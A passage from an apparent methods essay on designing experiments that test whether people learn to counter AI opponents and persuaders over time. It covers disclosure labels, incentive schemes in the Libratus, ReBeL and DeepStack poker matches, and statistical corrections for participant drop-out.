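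Repeatedly asking players who or what they face may make them suspicious, so a randomly chosen group should answer only at the end. Everyone should answer before being told. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of AI in romance scams, the researchers revealed which partner was the AI before asking participants whether they had been convinced that it was human, so hindsight may have affected their memories.

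By measuring players' beliefs, researchers can also estimate the effect of disclosure without lying to anyone. In the example, changing the neutral description to "an AI" lowers the win rate by 4 points and raises the average belief that the opponent is an AI from one-third to 1. Dividing −4 by two-thirds gives −6 points, the estimated effect of moving from certainty that the opponent is human to certainty that it is an AI. This works only if the effect is proportional to belief and the description changes nothing else.

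### Seven games with GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, truthfully told all 234 participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. Three groups knew they were playing with an AI chatbot powered by a language model, and the fourth knew they were playing with another participant. The AI was a fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each person played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, or "supergames", which had an 80% chance of continuing after every round. The groups also differed in when partners could chat.

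| Partner and chat | Participants | Both cooperate, supergames 1–3 | Both cooperate, supergames 5–7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 54 | 34% | 52% |
| AI, chat before each supergame | 72 | 79% | 83% |
| AI, chat before every round | 54 | 83% | 82% |
| Human, chat before every round | 54 | 65% | 70% |

With chat, cooperation with the AI was high from the start and hardly changed. Without chat, it rose by 18 points. GPT-5.2 cooperated in at least 98% of opening rounds in the group without chat, so people may have learned that they could rely on it to cooperate at the start. But general practice could also explain the rise, and the experiment had no late-starting group to rule this out. The last three supergames also lasted only ten rounds in total. Participants without chat cooperated in 58% of opening rounds and 46% of later ones, so shorter supergames would raise the average even if nobody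 learned anything.

With chat before every round, participants cooperated about 8 points more with the AI than with a human (p = 0.051). In the last three supergames, the difference was 3 points and far from significant. Anwar and Georgalos report no evidence of a "machine penalty" once people can communicate.

That describes the overall result fairly, but people may still have held the AI's identity against it. The comparison uses only the two groups that were told the truth about their partner, and GPT-5.2 behaved very differently from a human partner. It rarely defected first, and it wrote long messages about strategy. Its better behaviour could have hidden a penalty for being an AI, as in the earlier experiment with S++. The gap did appear in the opening round of each supergame, but by then participants had already chatted with their partner. The two groups also had different amounts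 of time to chat (120 seconds with the AI and 40 with a human) and came from different universities. A group that chatted with GPT-5.2 under a neutral description would help to separate the explanations. Anwar and Georgalos did not measure beliefs about the AI, and they suggest doing so as a next step.

### Partners, strangers and changing names

Experimental economists distinguish between "partner" designs, in which the same people play together throughout, and "stranger" designs, in which the experimenter reshuffles them after each round or game. In strict stranger designs, no two people meet twice. Strangers have little reason to build a reputation or punish someone for the sake of later rounds, and they can't use what they learned about a particular opponent.

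Anwar and Georgalos imitated a stranger design by clearing GPT-5.2's memory before each supergame. The AI kept no record of a participant's earlier play, but participants could remember how it had played. A new human partner may play quite differently from the last one, whereas the reset AI follows the same policy every time, so what participants learned about GPT-5.2 in the first supergame was still useful in the seventh.

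To control how much people can learn about an AI, an experimenter also has to control whether they can recognise it.

| What players see | What they can learn |
|---|---|
| The same AI under the same name in every session | Its habits, with knowledge carried over between sessions |
| The same AI under a new name in each session | Its habits within a session, and later only if they recognise its style |
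| Random rematching with humans and AIs, without names | Mainly habits that are common among the opponents they meet |

When players are randomly rematched and can't tell which opponents are AIs, they can miss even an obvious weakness. Suppose, for illustration, that a poker AI folds to a second raise 80% of the time, humans do so 40% of the time, and a quarter of opponents are copies of the AI. A player would see folds after 50% of second raises and have little reason to suspect that raising twice works so well against some opponents.

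*Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants played with two bots but thought there were four, each a different colour. The researchers changed the bots' colours and the difficulty halfway through so that people would judge each bot independently of earlier rounds. In *Learning in Repeated Games* (2014), Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues had 58 people play four games of 50 to 57 rounds, each with a different partner. The partners were another person and three algorithms. People could get used to a partner during a game, but the researchers took care that they didn't know whether it was a person or an algorithm.

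SearchBot's anonymous Diplomacy games are an example from outside the laboratory. The bot used several accounts, so even a regular on the site would have had trouble connecting its games. These results therefore can't show how long its advantage would last.

In games that reward cooperation, the difference between partner and stranger designs doesn't measure learning alone, because partners also care about their reputations. This matters much less in a purely competitive game, so an experimenter could have everyone play one against the same frozen AI, randomly assigning each player to see it under either a permanent name or a new name each session. If, for illustration, the AI won 55% of late rounds under its permanent name and 61% under new names, the 6-point difference would be learning that depends on recognising it. Both groups should receive the same description of what kind of opponent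 they face, or the comparison will mix the effect of that description with the effect of recognising the opponent.

### False identities and neutral wording

The fully crossed design requires the experimenter to mislead some participants. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues discuss a related ethical question, whether machines in everyday use should be allowed to hide what they are. They argue that the people affected must decide, but a machine can't ask for permission in each case without revealing that it is a machine, so people would have to agree on a general policy in advance. In an experiment, participants could consent beforehand to receiving incomplete or false information about their partner and learn the truth afterwards, although this warning would make some of them suspicious.

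Suspicion also threatens the experiment's validity. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024), each participant played ten rounds with ten partners, and the researchers worried that the quick succession might make participants suspect that the "human" partners weren't real. Participants who see through one false claim may doubt true ones in later experiments, which is one reason many economics laboratories forbid deception.

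Telling participants they face "a human or an AI" avoids lying to them, provided that they really could meet either. It also allows a fair comparison of human and AI behaviour, since everyone receives the same description. The persuasion quiz with Claude used similar wording. Its drawback is that it makes participants consider that they might face an AI, but this may not change their behaviour much. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), participants trusted a human partner 73% of the time and an AI 62% of the time. When they didn't know which they faced, their choices implied about the same payoffs as when they knew it was a human.

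Neutral wording should therefore be the default when comparing the AI's behaviour with a human's, and a false claim about the opponent needs a specific justification. One justification is that the risk under study is itself a false claim, as in a scam. Even then, it is worth trying neutral wording first and checking how many players believe they faced a human.

### Whether labels work over repeated contact

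Labelling a persuasive chatbot as an AI seems to do very little. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that a chatbot shifted attitudes by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with one, and they ruled out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. A label is unlikely to matter much when almost everyone recognises the chatbot anyway. Also showing people the chatbot's instructions, which told it what to argue for and to hide its aim, cut the shift to 6.3 points. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) similarly reports no detectable difference between a basic AI label and no label. Stronger warnings that the AI tended to flatter its users lowered their trust in it but had limited effect on how far they followed its advice.

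Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested only one conversation, and they warn that even disclosing intent may lose its effect as people get used to it. An experiment over several sessions could show the disclosure every time to one group, only the first time to another, and never to a third. If influence recovered only in the group that saw the disclosure every time, people would have stopped paying attention to it. If influence recovered only in the group that saw it once, they would have needed reminding.

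Bargaining experiments provide better evidence on repeated contact. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people divide 12 points in groups of three, where any two could agree on a split and leave out the third. Every player was human, but the screen labelled some of them as AI to the others. Nobody knew their own label, so it couldn't affect their play by changing how they saw themselves. In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less. The gap showed no clear change over ten rounds with the same partners, even though the players labelled as AI bargained like people.

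Labels thus seem to have a lasting effect in some games and almost none in conversation. One likely reason is that people learn something from a label when they see only a partner's moves, but nothing new when they can read its messages. Labels may also matter less when people can't see who did what. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that when participants received only anonymous feedback about the whole group, the group's behaviour predicted cooperation and the labels did not.

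### Matching the condition to the risk

The right disclosure condition depends on what people would know in the situation that the experiment is meant to represent.

| Real-world situation | What to tell participants about the opponent | Names |
|---|---|---|
| A company negotiates every month with a supplier's bot | It is an AI | The same name throughout |
| Bots play at online poker tables | It is a human or an AI | Whatever the site allows |
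| Covert accounts argue about politics | It is a human or an AI | A new name in each session |
| An AI runs a romance scam over several weeks | It is a human or an AI, or a false claim with ethical approval | The same name throughout |
| Auditors look for an AI's weaknesses | It is an AI, and which version | The same name and version throughout |

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. An experiment on lawful customer-service bots in the EU should therefore tell players that they are facing a bot, while an experiment on fraud has to allow for operators who ignore the rule.

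Neutral wording will probably make a scam look less effective than it is, because real victims get no hint that they may be talking to a machine. Participants who remain sure they met a human most closely match those victims. But their results can't be assumed to hold for everyone, since people who never suspect an AI may also be more trusting in general.

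## Paying players to keep learning

People who know exactly which AI they face still need a reason to study it. Looking for a counter-strategy takes effort and usually means losing some rounds. If finding one earns little, a sensible player settles for a style that does fairly well, and the AI's win rate levels off. This plateau looks like a lasting advantage, although people might have beaten the AI if they had kept looking.

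Boredom can make the AI appear to improve. In the Libratus match, each professional played about 1,500 hands a day, which took 10 to 11 hours according to HeraldNet. Engadget reports that with one day left and no realistic chance of catching up, Kim and Les planned to rush through the remaining hands. Careless play at the end of an experiment raises the AI's late win rate, which an analyst would use to estimate its lasting advantage.

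One proposed check is to multiply the pay by ten in a few randomly chosen blocks of late rounds, telling players just before each block starts. If the AI wins less often in those blocks, carelessness explains part of its late win rate. If it wins just as often, players may still have stopped looking for a counter-strategy much earlier, since even at the higher pay few would find one within a single block.

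### How pay affects the search for a better strategy

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) studied this kind of search in a task without an opponent. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods and chose its location, recipe, colour and price. In a letter, the previous manager described a strategy that worked well in the business district and said he had never tried another location. The best strategy was to sell a very different lemonade near the school. Moving there without changing the product reduced profits, so people had to accept some losses to find the best strategy.

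| How the researchers paid | Share of choices away from the business district, periods 1–10 | People at the best location in period 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half the profits from all 20 periods | 51% | 40% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 periods | 82% | 80% |

People who earned a share of every period's profits tended to fine-tune the old recipe, because each failed experiment cost them money. People on the fixed wage lost no money when they failed, but they also had no financial reason to search carefully. Only 55% of them kept careful records of their choices and profits, compared with 82% of those paid for the last ten periods. With about 50 people in each group, the gap between 60% and 40% could be chance (p = 0.087), but the advantage of paying for late periods was clear.

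Ederer and Manso also tried ending the experiment after ten periods for anyone whose profits were too low. Under this rule, only 45% of people finished at the best location, even when they were paid for late periods. Dropping players for losing too much early on would probably discourage exploration in the same way.

These results may not carry over fully to games against an AI, where no letter tells people which options nobody has tried. They also come from one laboratory. *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, a trial led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, aimed to repeat the comparison of the three pay schemes and was due to end in April 2026.

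Suppose an AI wins 64% of rounds against people who haven't found its weakness and 52% against those who have. If 40% of players find the weakness under one pay scheme and 80% find it under another, the AI's late win rate would be about 59% under the first scheme and 54% under the second. The AI would look 5 points stronger under the first scheme only because of how the experimenter paid the players.

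### When a player should explore

Suppose a player has R rounds left and is considering spending the next m of them on unfamiliar moves. Exploring lowers the chance of winning each of those rounds by c. With probability q it reveals a counter-strategy that raises the chance of winning every later round by g. If every win pays the same, exploring increases expected earnings when

q·g·(R − m) > c·m

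Suppose a player spends 20 rounds searching for a better strategy, and this lowers the chance of winning each of those rounds by 10 percentage points, so the player can expect to win 2 fewer of them. If the search has a one-in-four chance of raising the win rate by 12 points, it adds an average of 0.03 wins to every later round. The player then needs about 67 later rounds to make up the loss, or 87 rounds in total.

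In a 50-round experiment, the search yields only 0.9 wins, fewer than the player gives up by searching, so a player who wants to earn as much as possible shouldn't start it. In a 200-round experiment, it yields 5.4 wins, 3.4 more than the player gives up. The player should then explore immediately, because every round of delay leaves less time to use a discovery.

The size of the payment matters too. A net gain of 3.4 wins is worth $3.40 at $1 per win but only 17 cents at 5 cents per win, which few people would consider fair pay for 20 rounds of hard thinking.

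If a 50-round experiment pays only for the last 30 rounds, players lose no money by exploring in the first 20, so even a small chance of finding a better strategy makes exploring worthwhile. But players who explore deliberately do badly at first, which raises the AI's early win rate and exaggerates the novelty effect. A separate group that plays only a few rounds, all of them paid, would give a fairer estimate of how the AI does against newcomers.

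### Two pay schemes from poker

The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold* describes the $200,000 for Libratus's opponents as a reward meant to elicit their best play. Brown and Sandholm explain that each professional had a guaranteed $20,000. The remaining $120,000 depended on how much better each did than the worst of the four. If the organisers divided it in proportion to those margins, a player's pay in dollars was

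20,000 + 120,000 × (xᵢ − x_min) / Σⱼ(xⱼ − x_min)

where xᵢ is the player's final result in chips and x_min is the worst result.

| Player | Chips lost | Pay under this formula |
|---|---|---|
| Dong Kim | 85,649 | $74,300 |
| Daniel McAulay | 277,657 | $61,200 |
| Jimmy Chou | 522,857 | $44,400 |
| Jason Les | 880,087 | $20,000 |

Engadget's figure of about $75,000 for Kim fits this calculation. At the final scores, winning another 100 chips (one big blind) would have earned each of the top three between $3.70 and $5.50. Les would have earned nothing extra unless he made up more than 357,000 chips to overtake Chou. A player that far behind can gamble freely, because losing more chips doesn't reduce his pay.

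The scheme rewarded the professionals for outdoing one another. If each of the four had won 500,000 more chips, they would have beaten Libratus, but nobody's pay would have changed. So a player who shared a counter-strategy could expect to earn nothing extra if it helped everyone equally. The professionals still pooled their ideas every evening, so they probably cared about something besides the prize money, such as their pride or reputation.

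Kim later played 7,500 hands against ReBeL, a poker program from Facebook's AI laboratory. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, offered him this amount in dollars per hand:

1 + 0.05x

where x was his average winnings in big blinds per 100 hands. He would get at least $0.75 and at most $2 per hand, so his total pay could range from $5,625 to $15,000. This scheme rewarded him directly for doing well against the AI, since every extra big blind was worth $5 between those limits.

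But the minimum rate applied once his losses reached 5 big blinds per 100 hands, and he lost 16.5. Without that minimum, the formula would have paid him about 18 cents per hand. To earn more than the minimum, he would have had to cut his losses by more than 11.5 big blinds per 100 hands.

The incentive probably seemed real when he started, because he had lost only 2.9 big blinds per 100 hands to Libratus. If he came to realise how badly he was doing, his only remaining financial incentive was to finish. He could play at home, on his own schedule, with up to four games running at once, which made it easy to hurry. Paying 1 cent per big blind instead of 5 would still have rewarded improvement at losses of up to 25 big blinds per 100 hands, but the reward would have been much smaller.

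### Learning without an exact score

Brown and colleagues made Kim's pay fairer by basing it on a score adjusted to reduce the effect of luck, but this meant he did not know precisely how well he was doing during the experiment. His raw loss was 358 thousandths of a big blind per hand (standard error 188), and his adjusted loss was 165 (standard error 69).

The adjusted score would also have helped Kim learn. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of hands, a player who sees only raw results needs about seven times as many hands to judge whether a new tactic works as one who sees adjusted scores. Kim could still learn from ReBeL's bets and any cards it revealed, but he had a much harder time testing his conclusions.

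Delayed feedback slows learning as well. During the Libratus match, when the professionals noticed a possible change in the program's play, they would agree to carry on until they could check the day's hands in the evening. McAulay told Engadget that waiting cost them a lot of money.

An adjusted score for each hand might reveal how the AI judges its hidden cards. A reasonable compromise, proposed here, is to give players adjusted totals after each session, with a separate total for any tactic they declared beforehand.

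In persuasion experiments, the equivalent feedback is the correct answer. When Jones and colleagues withheld the answers, an adviser's bad record made no significant difference to how persuasive it was. Withholding them may be reasonable if real users would never learn them either. A flat curve from such an experiment shows how people respond without feedback. They might have learned to resist the AI if they had seen their mistakes.

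### Choosing what to reward

| Scheme | What it encourages | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for every round | Careful play from the start | People avoid exploring if the experiment is short |
| Pay for late rounds | Early exploration, then careful play | It inflates the AI's early win rate |
| A bounty for a repeatable winning strategy | A long search, including unlikely ideas | Most people earn nothing and may give up |
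| Tournament prizes | Doing better than other players | People hide discoveries, and those who are behind gamble |

Paying for late rounds is a good default for estimating a lasting advantage. Experimenters can add a bounty for the few players willing to search much longer than the rest. The bounty should depend on a new series of rounds against a frozen copy of the AI, because a past winning streak may be luck. A player with an even chance in each round has a 25% chance of winning at least 12 out of 20, but only a 0.3% chance of winning at least 120 out of 200.

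Even in the longer test, someone may pass by luck if many people try. If 100 such players each play 200 rounds, the chance of this is about one in four. The experimenter could therefore pay half the bounty for passing the test and the other half if a second player also passes by following the winner's written instructions. The second player's result would also show whether the strategy could spread to others.

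Sharing discoveries can also discourage people from exploring. *Incentives for Parallel Innovation* (Ederer, 2021) models two people who, in each of two periods, can use a familiar method or try a new one that is less likely to work at first. Both see the results before the second period, so each would prefer the other to take the risk. In a related laboratory experiment, people who could learn from one another explored less if their pay depended on their own performance from the start. They did best when the pay also rewarded the group's long-term success.

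The 50-round example shows why group pay helps. A player who searches gives up 2 wins and gains only 0.9 from the discovery, so no one would search for individual pay. If four players can all use the discovery after round 20, they gain 3.6 wins in total, and the group benefits from having one of them search. A team bonus for late rounds gives them a reason to choose someone to do it. An experimenter who wants to know what isolated individuals learn should keep the players apart and pay them separately.

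### Preparation between sessions

People can learn about an AI without playing it. Carnegie Mellon gave the professionals the records of their hands, so they could study Libratus every evening. They would probably have learned less from memory alone, and Libratus's lead would then have been weaker evidence of how well it could withstand study.

To measure how much preparation matters, an experimenter could randomly assign players to different activities between sessions. One group would spend an hour studying records of its own games against the AI, and another would study games between other players for the same time. Some players in each group could share notes, and some could have a coach. This help has to go to the people whose learning is being measured, unlike the £1,000 bonuses and coaching in the study of elite debaters, which went to the persuaders.

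Libratus had far more computing help than its opponents. Engadget reports that it used 15 million computing hours before the match and more for its nightly repairs. In IBTimes UK's *Humanity folds*, Chou complains that whenever the players found a weakness, it was gone the next day. This may exaggerate the effect of the repairs, which covered very few bet sizes. But if the players' discoveries did stop working, that could mean Libratus had no lasting weakness, or that four tired people couldn't keep up with a supercomputer.

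A win rate applies to the particular combination of resources the two sides had, so researchers should report both sides' resources together. For the AI, these include computing time before and during the match, data, and engineers' hours. For the humans, they include study hours, access to records and software, coaching, and pay. An AI that beats people who have an hour to study may lose to people who have a month. It may also win with a supercomputer but lose on the hardware its operator can afford.

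### Experts or ordinary users

Matches against poker professionals can test whether an AI beats the best human players, but they may reveal little about its effect on everyone else. In New Equipment Digest's *AI Dominance No Bluff; Beats World's Best Poker Players*, Darse Billings, then head of poker strategy at the gaming company Gamesys, says beating bad players is a completely separate problem from beating elite ones. A poker bot can be worth running if it makes modest profits from mediocre players, even if a professional would beat it.

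Manipulation is similar, because a system that fails against a fraud investigator may still mislead thousands of customers. To support a claim that an AI manipulates its users, researchers should test people like those users, with attention and stakes close to those of everyday life. Testing highly paid experts instead would probably make the AI look safer than it is.

Experts are more useful for finding out whether people can learn to resist the AI at all. If it still misleads well-paid specialists who have studied its past conversations and seen their own mistakes, ordinary users are unlikely to do better by themselves. The specialists need relevant expertise, though, because skill at spotting a bluff in poker may not help someone recognise misleading medical advice.

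Payment can also change what participants look for. If they can earn a bonus for detecting manipulation, they know to expect it, whereas real targets usually don't. In studies of ordinary users, it is better to pay participants for good decisions, such as choosing the cheaper loan, and let them work out whether the AI is helping.

An experimenter can test the effect of motivation by randomly assigning ordinary users to low or high pay for those decisions. Suppose that after 20 conversations the AI still misleads 60% of the low-paid group but only 45% of the high-paid group. The experimenter should estimate the durable advantage from the 45%, because that advantage concerns motivated people. If low-paid users give the AI as much attention as people do in everyday use, the 60% is the better estimate of how many people it would mislead in everyday use.

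## Players who drop out

In most long experiments, some participants leave before finishing the planned rounds, which researchers call attrition. Their departure can change the AI's win rate in a way that looks like learning.

Take an illustrative sample of 200 players. The AI wins 80% of rounds against the weaker half and 50% against the stronger half, so it wins 65% overall. After 20 rounds, 60 of the 100 weaker players get discouraged and leave. The others go on losing exactly as often as before, but the AI's average win rate is now

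(40 × 80% + 100 × 50%) / 140 = 58.6%

This fall of about 6 points is as large as the effect of opponent-specific learning in the earlier card-game example, and the two would look the same on a graph.

Successful players may also leave early, perhaps because they find the AI too easy or have already earned what they wanted. If 60 of the stronger players leave instead, the AI's win rate rises to 71.4%. This rise can hide real learning. If the remaining players learned enough to lower the AI's win rate by 6 points, it would be about 65%, roughly what it was before the others left.

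### Eleven finishers out of 33

DeepStack, a program for the same form of poker that Libratus played, faced a larger group of professionals, most of whom dropped out. In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) recruited 33 players from 17 countries through the International Federation of Poker and asked each to play 3,000 hands within four weeks. Eleven completed them, one after the deadline. The other 22 stopped after playing between 7 and 1,901 hands.

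The researchers included the hands of everyone who dropped out in DeepStack's overall result. Over all 44,852 hands, DeepStack won 486 thousandths of a big blind per hand after an adjustment for luck. It won 394 against the 11 players who completed 3,000 hands. The researchers tested individual results for significance only for those 11, and DeepStack's lead was significant against ten of them.

They also published each player's result, so readers can compare the players who finished with those who left. The group averages below are weighted by the number of hands each player played.

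| Hands completed | Players | Total hands | DeepStack's winnings per hand, in thousandths of a big blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 11 | 33,000 | 394 (± 41) |
| 516 to 1,901 | 7 | 9,185 | 869 (± 120) |
| 7 to 456 | 15 | 2,667 | 307 (± 158) |
| All | 33 | 44,852 | 486 (± 40) |

The seven players who left partway through lost more than twice as fast as the finishers. The 15 who left earlier seemed to do no worse than the finishers, though they played too few hands to be sure. They may therefore have left for other reasons, such as lack of time.

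Eighteen players completed at least 500 hands, and they lost an average of 581 if each player counts equally. If every player had lost at a constant rate, the average loss among those still playing would have fallen from 581 at hand 500 to 394 at hand 2,000, because the seven who dropped out had all left by then. Since DeepStack's strategy was fixed, an analyst could rule out an update to it and might wrongly conclude that the professionals were learning.

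Some finishers may really have learned. Their average includes later hands, played with more experience, that the dropouts never reached, so practice could explain part of the gap between 394 and 869. Moravčík and colleagues released the complete hand histories, so other researchers could check this by comparing the two groups over the same early hands. Either way, DeepStack's overall victory isn't in doubt, because it also clearly beat the finishers.

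### Giving people reasons to stay

Only the three best finishers in that study received prizes, of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars, so a professional who was losing badly had little financial reason to continue. A completion bonus that didn't depend on results would have given everyone a reason to finish. But such bonuses also reward rushing, so they work best alongside pay for good results in late rounds.

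Shorter sessions also help. The professionals who played DeepStack averaged 37 seconds of thinking per hand, and DeepStack averaged 7, so 3,000 hands would take about 37 hours at one table, although players could have up to four games open at once. An experimenter who needs that many hands can divide them into booked sessions of an hour or so and pay part of the completion bonus after each. However, people forget more between many short sessions than between a few long ones.

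Session length, gaps between sessions, reminders and pay should be the same in every group. If an AI replies instantly while human opponents take a minute, the group that plays humans will have longer sessions, and more of its players may drop out just because of the extra time.

Some people will leave anyway. One proposal is to offer a random sample of them a generous fee to return for the final session. Their results would show how they differ from the people who stayed, but not how much they would have learned from the rounds they missed.

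### Comparing people with themselves

Once players drop out, the simplest correction is to measure how each remaining player's results change over time. In the sample of 200, the AI beats every remaining player as often at the end as at the start, so the average change is zero and the false trend disappears.

Comparing only the players who stay works when people leave because of stable differences, such as skill, but it can fail when they leave because of luck. Suppose every player is exactly as good as the AI, and everyone who wins fewer than five of the ten rounds in the first session leaves. Those who stay won about 60% of their first ten rounds and will win about 50% of the next ten. The AI's win rate against these same people rises from about 40% to about 50%, although neither side has changed.

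Fitting a multilevel model to every player's rounds, including those of players who quit, reduces this problem because their bad luck balances the good luck of the players who stayed. In poker, adjusting scores for luck also helps, but players usually see only their raw winnings and may quit because of them.

### Weighting the people who remain

Inverse-probability weighting uses the remaining players to represent similar players who left. The analyst estimates the probability that each kind of player stays and weights each remaining player by 1 divided by that probability.

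In the sample of 200, suppose a practice session against a standard opponent has shown who is weaker and who is stronger. The weaker players had a 40% chance of staying, so each of the 40 who remain gets a weight of 2.5. All the stronger players stayed, so each gets a weight of 1. The weighted win rate is

(40 × 2.5 × 80% + 100 × 1 × 50%) / (40 × 2.5 + 100 × 1) = 65%

which is the figure from before anyone left.

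The analyst has to assume that, among players with the same practice results, those who left would have done as well as those who stayed. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". The assumption fails if people stay because they are starting to win. Suppose the 40 remaining weaker players have learned enough to cut the AI's win rate against them to 65%, while the 60 who left would have gone on losing 80% of rounds. The AI's true average win rate against all 200 players would then be 62%, but weighting would give 57.5% and so exaggerate the learning.

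Lee (2008) makes a similar objection in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, a study of Job Corps, a training programme for disadvantaged young Americans. Researchers can observe wages only for people who have jobs, and people decide whether to work partly based on the wage they could get. Assuming that wages are missing at random therefore contradicts the standard economic theory of that decision. A player deciding whether to continue against an AI probably also considers the chance of winning.

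### Bounds that assume less

An analyst who doubts this assumption can report a range instead of a single figure. Lee describes a worst-case method by Horowitz and Manski that fills in the missing results with the most extreme possible values. In the sample of 200, the AI's win rate against the 60 people who left could be anything from 0 to 100%, so its win rate against all 200 lies between 41% and 71%. The method needs no assumption about who left, but the range is too wide to show whether the AI has an advantage.

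Lee's own method usually gives narrower bounds for comparing two randomly assigned groups. Suppose 100 people start playing the AI in the first session, and another 100 play other opponents until the last session, when both groups face the AI. By then, 70 people remain in the early group and 80 in the late group. The AI wins 57% of rounds against the early group and 63% against the late group, an apparent learning effect of 6 percentage points.

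The late group has kept some players of a kind that the early group lost. As a share of the people remaining in the late group, they make up

p = (0.80 − 0.70) / 0.80 = 12.5%

or 10 people out of 80. Nobody can tell which 10, so the analyst tries both extremes. If the AI wins 84% of rounds against the 10 people who do worst, removing them lowers the late group's average to 60%. If it wins 42% against the 10 who do best, removing them instead raises the average to 66%. The effect of the additional exposure is therefore between 3 and 9 points, before allowing for chance. These numbers are again illustrative.

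The range applies to people who would have stayed in either group. It also depends on monotonicity, the assumption that group assignment can change people's decisions to stay in only one direction. Here, early exposure to the AI may cause some people to leave, but it must not cause anyone to stay who would have left the late group. Lee points out that the data on results and drop-out cannot fully test this assumption.

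This assumption can make the bounds much narrower. Four years into the Job Corps study, more than 40% of people had no job and so no wage. The worst-case bounds on the wage effect ran from about −75% to +80%, while Lee's ran from −3.7% to 11.2%, even after allowing for chance. Lee's bounds are narrower when the two groups' drop-out rates are closer, so a study that loses many people can still give a precise answer if the rates are similar and monotonicity holds.

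Weighting and bounds are most convincing when they agree. Hackenburg and colleagues used both to check their follow-up survey on persuasion, and the AI's lead held under both methods.

### Why equal drop-out rates are not enough

Attrition can bias a comparison even when both groups lose the same share of people, because different kinds of people may have left. Suppose two groups each start with 100 weaker and 100 stronger players. One group plays the AI, and 60 of its weaker players get discouraged and quit. The other group plays other people, and 60 of its stronger players get bored and quit. Both groups have lost 30% of their members. When everyone who remains then plays the same AI, it wins 59% of rounds against the first group and 71% against the second. Nobody has learned anything, but the gap of about 13 points (before rounding) looks like a large learning effect.

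Lee's bounds would not help here because monotonicity fails. The drop-out rates are equal, so the method would remove nobody, and both bounds would equal the false effect of 13 points.

Researchers rely heavily on comparing drop-out rates between groups to check for bias. Ghanem, Hirshleifer and Ortiz-Becerra (2019), in *Testing Attrition Bias in Field Experiments*, reviewed 96 economics field experiments that had measured outcomes before the treatment began. The experimenters compared drop-out rates in 79% of them, but compared the characteristics of the people who remained or left in only 61%. Ghanem and colleagues show that equal rates rule out bias only under additional assumptions. Groups can also remain comparable when their rates differ, for example if a server failure disconnects a random fifth of one group.

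They recommend comparing people's results from before the experiment. Those who stayed should have similar results in both groups, and so should those who left. For conclusions about everyone who started, the people who stayed should also resemble the people who left. In the example, a practice session would reveal the problem, because weaker players make up 29% of those remaining in one group and 71% in the other. A game experiment should therefore include scored practice against a standard opponent before anyone plays the AI. Even then, the comparison may miss differences that practice doesn't measure, such as patience.

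### Games abandoned midway

Some people leave in the middle of a game, so the experimenter needs a rule for scoring unfinished games. Suppose people finish 80 out of 100 games and abandon the other 20, and the AI wins 50 of the finished games.

| How the experimenter scores the 20 abandoned games | AI's win rate | When this is reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| As losses for the person who left | 70% | People leave because they are losing |
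| As missing | 62.5% | Connections fail regardless of the position |
| By position, giving the AI an average 75% chance of winning | 65% | A reliable way to judge positions exists |

Treating abandoned games as missing can create a false trend. If people gradually learn to quit hopeless games sooner, more of the AI's wins disappear from the data and the AI seems to get weaker. Counting these games as losses for the human avoids that, but it also credits the AI with wins when people quit because it is slow or irritating.

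When people leave for mixed reasons, the best compromise is to score each unfinished game by the position at the time the player left, provided that the AI being tested does not do the scoring. KataGo's evaluations, for example, were badly wrong in games it was losing to the cyclic attack. Even a strong engine can mispredict how a game would have ended, because a position that a perfect player would win may be very hard for a person. It is better to base the score on how often people of similar skill won from similar positions in finished games.

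In software trials, Sadeghi and colleagues either count an absent user's clicks as zero or leave that user out for the period. Zero is accurate for clicks because an absent user made none, but an unfinished game has no true result. For games, it is safest to choose one rule for counting unfinished games in advance, record why each game ended, and report the win rate under the other rules as well. The choice makes little difference when one side wins nearly every game. If OpenAI had left out the 3,140 abandoned Arena games, OpenAI Five's win rate would have been 99.0% instead of 99.4%.

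The experimenter also has to define when a silent person has left. On the platform that Hackenburg and colleagues used, a conversation ended automatically once either side had been inactive for four minutes. In a persuasion experiment, the experimenter can still ask the person for a final opinion instead of guessing the result.

### Replacements and reporting

Experimenters often recruit new people to replace those who leave. This keeps the sample size up but lowers the players' average exposure to the AI. Suppose 100 people play sessions of ten rounds, and after each session a random 20 leave and 20 newcomers replace them. At the start of the fifth session, the average player has played about 24 rounds against the AI, not 40. On the earlier illustrative learning curve with an asymptote of 52%, the AI would win 57.1% of the next rounds instead of 53.6%. It would therefore appear to keep more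 of its early lead than it does against experienced players.

When new players replace those who drop out, analysts should count each person's exposure from that person's own first round, not from the start of the experiment. Analysts can compare the replacements with experienced players, but this is less reliable than using a group that the experimenter randomly assigned to start late, because people who sign up in the fifth week may differ from those who signed up in the first.

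A good report states how many people started, how many remained after each session and how the AI did against them, grouped by how many rounds they completed. For the original sample of 200, with 50 rounds planned, it would look like this:

| Rounds completed | Players | AI's win rate, rounds 1–20 | AI's win rate, rounds 21–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 80% | – |
| 50 | 140 | 59% | 59% |
| Everyone still playing | 200, then 140 | 65% | 59% |

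The second-to-last row shows that players who finished did no better in the later rounds than in the first 20. The bottom row alone would suggest that people learned to resist the AI.

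## How many rounds are enough

No single number of rounds makes an AI's win rate trustworthy, because an experiment needs both enough data to distinguish a real change from luck and enough rounds per person for learning to level off. Recruiting more people reduces the effect of luck but doesn't give each person more experience with the AI.

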